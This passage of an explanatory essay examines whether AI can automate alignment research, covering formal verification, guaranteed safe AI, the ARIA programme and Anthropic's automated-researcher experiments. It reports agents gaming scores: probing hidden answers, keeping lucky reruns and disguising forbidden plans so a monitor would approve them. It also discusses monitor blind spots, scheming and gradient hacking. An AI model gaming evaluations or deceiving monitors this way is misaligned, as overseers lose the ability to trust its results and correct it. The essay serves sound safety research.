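where K measures how much the layer can amplify an error and δ is the new error that the description adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. The paper's experiments used small language models that write children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the bounds for a whole model were too weak to prove anything.

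Researchers can also make the problem easier by limiting the inputs a proof covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about what a network attends to, but only for inputs very similar to a given example. Such a proof cannot rule out different behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, would relax the standard of proof instead. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes *heuristic explanations*, which can treat small effects as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This might work for much larger networks, but it produces an estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate would be wrong if the small effects combined in a harmful way that nobody had noticed.

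### Why "the model is honest" has no agreed specification

Even if these methods worked for the largest models, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Each theorem by Gross and colleagues states that a network's average score on a set of inputs is at least some number, and researchers choose both the inputs and the rule for scoring the outputs. When the task is to find the largest number, the rule is easy to write. It gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A proof about honesty would need a rule that gives 1 point to an honest answer and 0 to a dishonest one.

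A rule against deception has to depend on what the model believes, not just on whether its answers are true. A model that repeats a common misconception may be honest but mistaken, and one that gives a correct answer it believes to be false is trying to deceive. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that this requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI system, which is hard when people do not understand how the system works inside.

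People would also have to agree on whether a model is lying in borderline cases, such as when it plays a character or says only true things but leaves out the one that matters. Different answers would lead to different specifications, and a model could satisfy one and violate another.

Researchers could use a proxy for honesty, such as a second network trained to detect lies. In principle, they could then prove that the detector rarely flags the model's answers. The theorem would be about the detector as much as the model, and researchers would still have to show that the detector recognizes lies, including kinds that were not in its training data.

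An average score is also a poor measure of some dangers. A model that is honest 99.9999% of the time would still lie about 1,000 times in a billion answers, and a scheming model could save its lies for when they matter most. When Filan raised a similar concern, Gross replied that researchers could use the same method to give more weight to rare inputs, or to try to prove that no bad input exists, though he warned that the resulting bounds could be much weaker.

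Researchers are still working on the definitions. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000. One is meant to formalize the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to report what it really knows.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get guarantees without understanding a network's beliefs. In *guaranteed safe AI*, people check what a system's actions would do to the world. This takes three components:

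- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI helps run a power grid. The world model would describe how demand, generators and power lines behave. The specification might be that the chance of a blackout in the next hour stays below one in a million. Whenever the AI proposed a change, it would have to supply a proof that the change met this limit, and the grid would carry out the change only if the verifier accepted the proof. The proof would hold within the world model even if the AI were a scheming black box.

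In practice, the safety guarantee depends on how well the world model matches reality. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000.

Attempts to guarantee that an AI system is safe can have several levels of ambition. At the low end, the world model is a simulator that nobody understands, and human raters judge safety by intuition. Further up, experts have checked every part of the world model, and people have written precise specifications for limited properties, as engineers already do for some aircraft controllers. At the top, the specification includes everything that people might want in any situation. The middle levels are realistic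 for a power grid but much less so for a chatbot that gives advice on any subject, because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that the proposal to prove an AI safe using a world model has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because developers would have to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, does not oppose formal methods in general, but he would rather developers spent the time studying specific threats directly. His example is a proposal to require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is harmless to people. He thinks biologists know far too little for such a proof to be possible.

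In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. A commenter on the piece explains why it is much easier to show that a program is secure than that it is harmless. You can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because this depends only on the program. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, you would need a description of every system it might contact, including any undiscovered bugs.

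Some critics also argue that verification is impossible in principle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents the theorem stated in its title. This objection is weaker, because nobody needs to certify every safe program. Engineers can design a particular system so that its safety is easy to prove, as Steve Omohundro, a supporter of formal verification, replied to a similar argument in the comments on Dickson's essay.

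*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection about world models by distinguishing accuracy from precision. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact value. If the model allows for everything that might happen, a proof of safety within it also holds in reality. The system can also compare its observations with the model while it runs, and hand over to a simpler, more cautious controller if they don't match. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down lets people examine them.

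These replies are convincing for some systems, but a model can allow for so many possibilities that it becomes useless. A model of a person that permits any reaction to any sentence is certainly accurate, but a verifier using it could never approve a sentence as safe. One commenter asked how anyone would build a model of human psychology that is cautious enough to trust and still useful. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

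Supporters also expected AI to make proofs and models much easier to produce. They were right about proofs, as the formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups show. But the critics mainly doubt the world model and the specification, and proving things faster does not show that either is correct.

An automated alignment researcher usually produces claims, such as "this training method makes models more honest", and no world model exists in which a verifier could check them. Guaranteed safe AI could therefore at most let people use an untrusted AI for narrower jobs, such as writing software that comes with a proof.

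### What happened to the ARIA programme

The largest test of these ideas is a British government programme led at first by David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme started in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

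The programme is due to run until late 2027, but its aims have changed. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from developing specialized AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper also became less likely. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is a technical adviser to the programme.

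ARIA's stated reasons for the change of direction concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change does not show that the mathematics failed. But the programme is no longer set up to test the most ambitious claim, that a gatekeeper could make powerful general-purpose AI safe. Secure software is a more promising target because its specifications are easier to write. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, the specifications and assumptions will increasingly be what people have to trust, and part of the programme aims to help people check them.

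### Research software and statistics

Verified software could also help alignment researchers more directly, because most of their experiments depend on code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explores formal verification as an alternative to the tests that coding agents can write and run themselves. A proof covers every input, including those the agent didn't think to test.

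For example, an experiment is misleading if the questions used to test a model were also in its training data. A researcher could specify that the program dividing up the data must never put the same question in both sets:

for every question q in the test set, q is not in the training set.

An agent could then prove that its program always does this. The proof would rule out exact copies, but the training set could still contain the same question in slightly different words. To exclude reworded questions, the researcher would have to define when two questions are similar enough to count as the same, which is much harder.

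Some of what an AI can do will probably never fit into a program that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can usually write her method for steering a rocket as a program, but cannot write down how she recognizes her mother. Code that calculates a benchmark score is like the rocket program, while judging that a model's answer is evasive is more like recognizing one's mother.

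The theorems behind statistical methods are also good candidates for proof. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager describes a library of Lean proofs about machine learning. The library covers *proper scoring rules*, which reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. This matters for safety assessments, which should give honest probabilities.

One such rule is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p. The expected penalty is then

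p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the best strategy is to report p. The proof is short and certain, but the rule can only be used if someone eventually finds out whether the event happened. Rain forecasts are easy to score the next day, but nobody may learn whether an AI was scheming until it is too late. A forecaster may also care more about getting a dangerous AI released than about its score.

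Other theorems show how much a series of successful tests can establish. Suppose a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, and each mile carries the same independent risk. If that risk were 3 in a million, the chance of no failures would be only about 5%, so the risk is probably lower. Lean could check this calculation, but not the assumption that future miles will be like past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers might become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. The assumption is even less safe for an AI that can tell when people are testing it.

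A paper can contain both Lean proofs and experiments; *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes with Lean formalizations and code for experiments on language models. Readers of such papers need to track which conclusions rest on the proofs and which on the experiments. The table below makes this distinction for the main kinds of claim in alignment research.

| Kind of claim | What can be proved | What must be assumed |
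|---|---|---|
| Debate helps a judge reach the right answer | An honest debater usually wins under the rules of the protocol | Human judgments are right, models can predict them, and training produces honest debaters |
| An agent will accept correction | An agent with certain objectives will do so | Training has given the real system those objectives |
| A network performs a task well | Its average score is above some minimum, so far only for very small networks | The score measures the right thing, and the theorem covers the inputs the network will meet |
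| A model is honest | Nothing yet, except about proxies | The proxy matches what people mean by honesty |
| A system will not cause serious harm | Its actions meet the specification within a world model | The world model allows for everything relevant, and the specification leaves out no serious harm |
| Research code is correct | The program meets its specification for every input | The specification describes the experiment that the researchers meant to run |
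| Data support a statistical conclusion | The conclusion follows if certain conditions hold | The data meet those conditions, for example by being independent and representative |

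## What can experiments with a measurable score settle?

Researchers can test a claim like "this training method makes models more honest", though nobody can yet prove it. They choose a benchmark, measure a model's score, train the model with the new method, and measure again. The result doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds the paper convincing. Automatic scoring also suits AI agents, because they can try hundreds of ideas and quickly find out which ones raise the score.

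Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 provide the most detailed evidence on how well this works. In April, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. In August, they tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. The agents outscored human researchers both times, but they also cheated, and some of the gains are less certain than the headline scores suggest.

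### Weak teachers and strong students

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give a full account of the April experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They call its 0-to-1 score *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "method" is the student's accuracy after training with the method, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is at 60% and the ceiling is 80%, each percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so a two-point measurement error would change it by 0.1.

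The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best had a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 total hours of work cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. They could invent new methods while the researchers were adapting existing ones, and two people cannot work 800 hours in a week. But a developer who wants a better method may not care whether the comparison was fair, and $22 per agent-hour is cheap for research.

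People could also still check the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward future agents only for results.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

A method can score well because it suits one dataset. To test for this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The agents could adjust settings but not change the methods. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which were much worse for code.

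The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method compares the teacher's answer with the student's own guess, estimates which is more likely to be right, and trains the student on the corrected answers. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

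Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was partly to blame for the null result. They had asked Sonnet to name the better reply with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Letting Sonnet reason first might have helped, but they did not try this. The method may therefore still work on large models, but the score of 0.78 on a small model was a poor guide to the result on a large one.

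### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these forms of reward hacking:

- On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher.
- On coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, and kept the luckiest.
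- They worked out some of the hidden answers by changing their submissions and watching how the score moved.

The experiment was meant to show how people could supervise an AI whose answers they cannot check. Running a program is normally a sensible way to check it, but because this checks the answer directly, we learn nothing from it about how to supervise an AI when such checks are impossible.

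The usual defence is a *held-out test*, which the researcher cannot see or optimize for. Wen and colleagues held out test questions, including some from other datasets. But they allowed agents unlimited submissions for scoring, so the agents could optimize for the test without seeing it. Limiting submissions stopped the hacking only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

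Some shortcuts also worked on the questions from other sources. If the most common answer is usually right in two collections of mathematics problems, a method that exploits this will pass a test on either one. A held-out test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that test. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did when they moved methods from chat to mathematics and coding.

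### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August experiment. The experiment used problems with public benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that errors can go unnoticed when success depends on flawed human judgment.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read the literature, propose a method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score, and share the result with the others.

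The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 36%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%. A method scored zero overall if it made no progress on one of the benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one and neglecting the rest.

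The team added several safeguards, some of which would have stopped hacks from the April experiment.

For each failure, it kept one benchmark hidden. The hidden data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' account had no permission to read it. For deception, the hidden benchmark came from a different source and gave models different incentives to deceive. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already using, which made the test easier to pass.

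Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and a separate evaluator ran the benchmarks and returned only overall scores. This stopped the agents from working out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and explaining why it should work. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not invent a new explanation afterwards. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

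One monitor read the code before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the model on text written by the agent or a larger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they did not match. If an agent then edited its code, it had to get approval again.

### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the score on all ten failures, by the amounts Chen and colleagues give in their original report:

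| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
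| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so the other tests matter more. On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model in all ten comparisons. If the training had made no difference, each comparison would have been like a coin toss, and ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

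The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents difficult situations and converses with the model under test, and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

The methods also worked when the team used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is still small by current standards. In a further experiment, agents worked on ten failures at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and improved all ten.

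Taken together, these results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just learn the quirks of particular benchmarks.

### Did the agents really beat human experts?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

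But the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to test it. The agents could try something, see the score, and try again about 150 times. That feedback matters a great deal when failing to improve on one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. Researchers who had seen an early result might have fixed some of these ideas.

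The choice of comparison also affects how large the agents' lead looks. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human proposals. Claude's best method did only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

The authors see this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid the researchers $150 an hour.

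But people may not need to supply the initial ideas. The team started 30 runs from a human proposal and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In the April experiment, the agents had done better when staff gave each one a different starting direction, but those directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

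The trial closest to the plan of having agent N align agent N+1 used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet could create training examples but not invent new training methods.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

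This is impressive for so little data, but it does not show that Sonnet had almost matched Anthropic's own process. Sonnet spent the whole 60 hours trying to raise its score on this audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The audit also covered only ten failures, while a released model has to behave well in many other ways, and Anthropic mentions political bias as one problem the experiment did not measure. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that developers use to make models better at other tasks.

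Sonnet was also only slightly weaker than the model it was training. They scored 156 and 158, respectively, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen after a large jump in capability.

### How much of the gain is luck?

Any benchmark score is partly luck, because a model might do slightly better or worse on a different set of questions. The highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one.

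Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each produces a model that would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. The benchmark has 200 questions, which is about the average in the August experiment. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from the true value, is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of 150 such scores will on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. The winner would score 59% even though it is no better than the others. On a fresh set of questions, it would most likely score about 50%.

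The bias in the real experiment was probably smaller than this. The methods were not equally good, each score combined several benchmarks, and all the models answered the same questions, so some of the luck was shared. Luck could account for a noticeable part of a smaller gain, such as the 26% for sycophancy, but it could not explain an 82% reduction in deception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that luck makes their top scores too high.

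Freezing the papers in advance stops an agent from changing its explanation after seeing the result. But if 150 agents each freeze a paper and the team reports the best result, that result is still likely to be lucky. The team needs to test the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

The hidden benchmarks did this for the top-scoring method. But the team also used them to choose which of the three leading methods to test further, so they were not an independent check on that choice. The resulting bias is small, since the best of three equally good methods scores only about 0.8 standard errors too high on average. The team notes that the Petri audit played no part in the selection, which makes it the better test of the chosen method.

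### What the capability check could miss

Training can make a model safer by making it less useful, for example by teaching it to refuse every request. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each trained model on 300 exam questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a word limit. They rejected a method if it made the model significantly worse on any of these.

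The check rejected a method only if the score dropped significantly, meaning that the 95% confidence interval after training was entirely below the one before. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true scores that are reasonably consistent with a result. Suppose a model follows 75% of the 200 instructions before training and 63% afterwards. The intervals are roughly 69% to 81% and 56% to 70%. They overlap slightly, so the method passes even though the score dropped by 12 points.

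Chen and colleagues calculate that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate decline.

The ability to follow instructions probably did decline. Scores on exam questions and mathematics mostly held up, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way, even though the results aren't fully independent because some of the methods started from the same model.

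The team seems to have recognized that its first description was too strong. The original abstract said the methods worked "while preserving general capability". The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says "largely preserving", and its title no longer includes "reliably".

A larger sample would make the check more sensitive. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. With 800 questions instead of 200, the check would have detected drops of around 6 points, but each of the 1,601 methods would have taken longer to test. It would be faster to use the short test during the search and a much longer one only for the few methods that the team planned to report.

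### Who checked the agents?

After the runs, the team searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged suspicious passages, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. They identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and the team did not report it as a winner.

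This is reassuring about the cheating that the monitors found, but the 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating, and nobody knows how much the monitors missed. The monitor that approved code before it ran was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. If Opus fails to recognize that a trick breaks the rules, it may use the trick as a researcher and approve it as a monitor. To estimate how much the monitors miss, a team could plant known examples of cheating in the records and count how many the monitors find, much as researchers test AI reviewers with planted errors.

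Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning, though future models may not. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would help if the remaining cheating is no harder to detect.

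The Petri audits had a similar weakness because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the model's behaviour. If Sonnet had a blind spot about some kind of deception, it might never create a situation that brought out that deception, and might not recognize it if it appeared anyway. A judge from another company would help, although models from different companies also share many mistakes. People could also rate a random sample of the conversations and compare their ratings with the judge's.

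### When a higher score does not mean a safer model

An experiment can show that the score rose on a particular test, but to call the model safer is to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. In several cases in the August experiment, the score rose but the model was no safer, or was safer only because it had become less useful.

In one experiment, the team had agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection using a single benchmark. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. When the team repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, three groups of agents each raised the score on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not used was close to zero. The gains in the main experiment carried over better, probably because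 the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once.

The agents could also raise the safety score by making models refuse more. In the experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points on a combined safety measure, but the team rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt the team accepted got 21.6 points, less than half as many.

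Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, found a similar problem in a smaller experiment. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore safe behaviour to a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. The agent could test its attempts repeatedly on 338 questions, but they held out another 337 until it had chosen a final version.

On the held-out questions, the final version gave harmful help in 1 of 663 graded answers, compared with 470 before training. Its combined score was 93, compared with 80 for Google's official release. But it also refused 25 of 348 harmless requests, or 7%, up from none. Before seeing the result, Skye and Eam had decided to reject any version that raised the refusal rate by more than five percentage points, so this one failed. If they had not set the limit in advance, it would have been tempting to accept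 the model because of its high combined score.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods with higher benchmark scores did better in Petri audits. They took four methods from different points in the rankings for two of the failures and ran 100 audits on each. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Rank by benchmark score | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
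| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Every method in the table had improved scores on its benchmarks, but the lowest-ranked method for deception made the model behave worse in the audit than it did without the training. From there to the middle of the rankings, higher benchmark scores went with much safer behaviour, but above the middle, behaviour in the audit improved little or not at all.

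During the second half of the rise in benchmark scores, the agents may have been learning the benchmarks' peculiarities, or the models may have kept getting safer by amounts too small for 100 audits to detect. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a developer should not assume that a method with twice the benchmark score makes a model twice as safe.

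Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. In the experiments on larger models, each audit had 548 conversations. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 10,000 such conversations, the behaviour would have about a 5% chance of appearing in an audit. The agents could not train away a failure that almost never affected their score. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so agents could not spend only 30 minutes testing each of hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that work on such failures will fall behind work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

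Scored experiments can therefore settle whether one method beats another on a given test and, with good held-out data, whether the advantage extends to similar tests. Both teams released their code, so other researchers can check these results without trusting Anthropic or its agents. But people still chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the limits on refusals. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that agents could take over running experiments without taking over designing the measures, which is often the hardest part.

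## What remains a matter of judgment, and can debate reduce it?

Anthropic's agents found methods that raised a score, but people had decided what the score should measure. Somebody also has to choose which statement to prove. At least four kinds of judgment remain after agents have proved and measured everything they can.

Somebody has to judge whether a specification captures what people want. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that carries out a research project in social science. Its instructions would probably describe the question and the data, but they might not forbid calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analysing only the most surprising one. The agent could do this while following its instructions exactly and reporting only correct numbers, but the main finding would probably be a fluke.

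People also have to judge how much a proxy reveals about behaviour in real use. Researchers often study *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately train to misbehave. Suppose a new detector catches 95% of the lies a small model organism tells. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to judge how relevant such an experiment is to whether agent N+1 is scheming. Agent N+1 might hide its goals in ways the small model never learned.

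Funders and research leaders have to judge which directions deserve effort. When ARIA changed the aims of its Safeguarded AI programme, no experiment could have settled whether this was the right choice, and nobody will see what the original plan would have produced.

Finally, assessors have to judge what the evidence shows as a whole. Suppose dozens of papers assume that agent N+1 cannot manipulate its own training to protect its goals, a strategy called *gradient hacking*. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if the agent learns to do this, those papers all fail at once. An assessor could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

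### Can better tools remove the need for judgment?

There is a general argument that specifications and proxies can't remove the need for human judgment. To check whether a specification is right, people need something to compare it with. If they use a second, more detailed specification, they have to check that one too, and so on until somebody decides that a statement describes what people want. The same problem arises with proxies. Researchers can test whether an honesty benchmark predicts how a model behaves in a realistic simulation, but then somebody has to judge whether the simulation is realistic enough.

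The argument shows that some judgment always remains, but not how much. In Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, people have to judge only the statement and its definitions, which are a tiny part of the whole.

People can also catch a bad specification without having a perfect one. If two people define "harmful advice" independently and their definitions classify a case differently, at least one definition needs to be re-examined. People can also see that a definition is wrong if it allows instructions for poisoning a neighbour, even if they don't agree on a complete account of harm.

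However, a shorter specification isn't always easier to judge. The four-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to judge because mathematicians agree on what its terms mean, but a definition of honesty of the same length could leave every hard question about honesty unanswered.

### Carlsmith's case for automating the easier research first

Carlsmith thinks AI can help with the remaining judgments if people automate alignment research in the right order. He is most optimistic about work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, because they have a good record of evaluating ordinary science and mathematics. Their record is much weaker in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where, as in conceptual alignment research, they have to rely on thinking about the arguments.

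Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual work. One of the two broad approaches to improve is examining the research itself, with AI systems helping the human reviewers. He is unsure how much this help can achieve, and finds it hard to imagine that it would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

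The other approach is to examine the AI that produced the research. People could study how its behaviour on tasks they can check relates to its behaviour on tasks they can't, and use tools that reveal its internal workings. Automated researchers could run far more of these studies than people could.

Carlsmith also takes some comfort in companies' desire to automate other sciences and even AI development. Work in these fields is also hard to evaluate, so companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he warns that mistakes in alignment may do more harm, and that the solutions may arrive after AI has become dangerous. A scheming AI could also do honest work in other sciences and sabotage only the alignment research.

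### Would plausible but wrong research get through?

Critics have objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual insight too. For example, some sources report that brain cells reabsorb certain signaling chemicals in about 1 millisecond, and others report about 10. Repeating the experiments might confirm both numbers. The likely explanation is that the shorter time measures how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between the cells, and that somebody wrongly assumed the cells were reabsorbing it. An AI trained only to produce testable results might never learn to notice an assumption like this.

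Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it requires. Once someone suggests the explanation about drifting, further measurements can test it. Relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

This reply doesn't deal with omissions. People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper overlooks something important, but they can't easily confirm a claim that nothing is missing. One response is that the AI only has to notice about as much as good human researchers do, which people could estimate by testing it on papers with known gaps. Such a test would be useful, but it can include only gaps that somebody has found, and every system in Litvak's benchmark missed the same seven deletions.

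John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that plausible but wrong work is a bigger danger than scheming. In his scenario, developers ask an AI how to align a superintelligence and get an answer that looks right but is wrong. They don't know how to solve the problem themselves, so they miss the mistake and build the superintelligence.

Commercial pressure offers only partial protection against this. A company that relies on bad biology will eventually find that its drug doesn't work, which gives it a reason to improve its AI. But a wrong theory about superintelligence might not visibly fail until someone builds a superintelligent system. Until then, the theory's supporters could train other researchers and decide whom to hire, as sometimes happens in fields where no experiment can settle a dispute.

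Carlsmith's proposal therefore depends heavily on whether good work on checkable tasks is evidence of good work on the others.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could train an AI on research tasks that people can judge reliably and hope that what it learns carries over, or *generalizes*, to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Because it is hard to tell whether such an experiment works, developers could instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task they can score automatically. To predict well, the AI might have to learn a lot about what makes models honest or dishonest.

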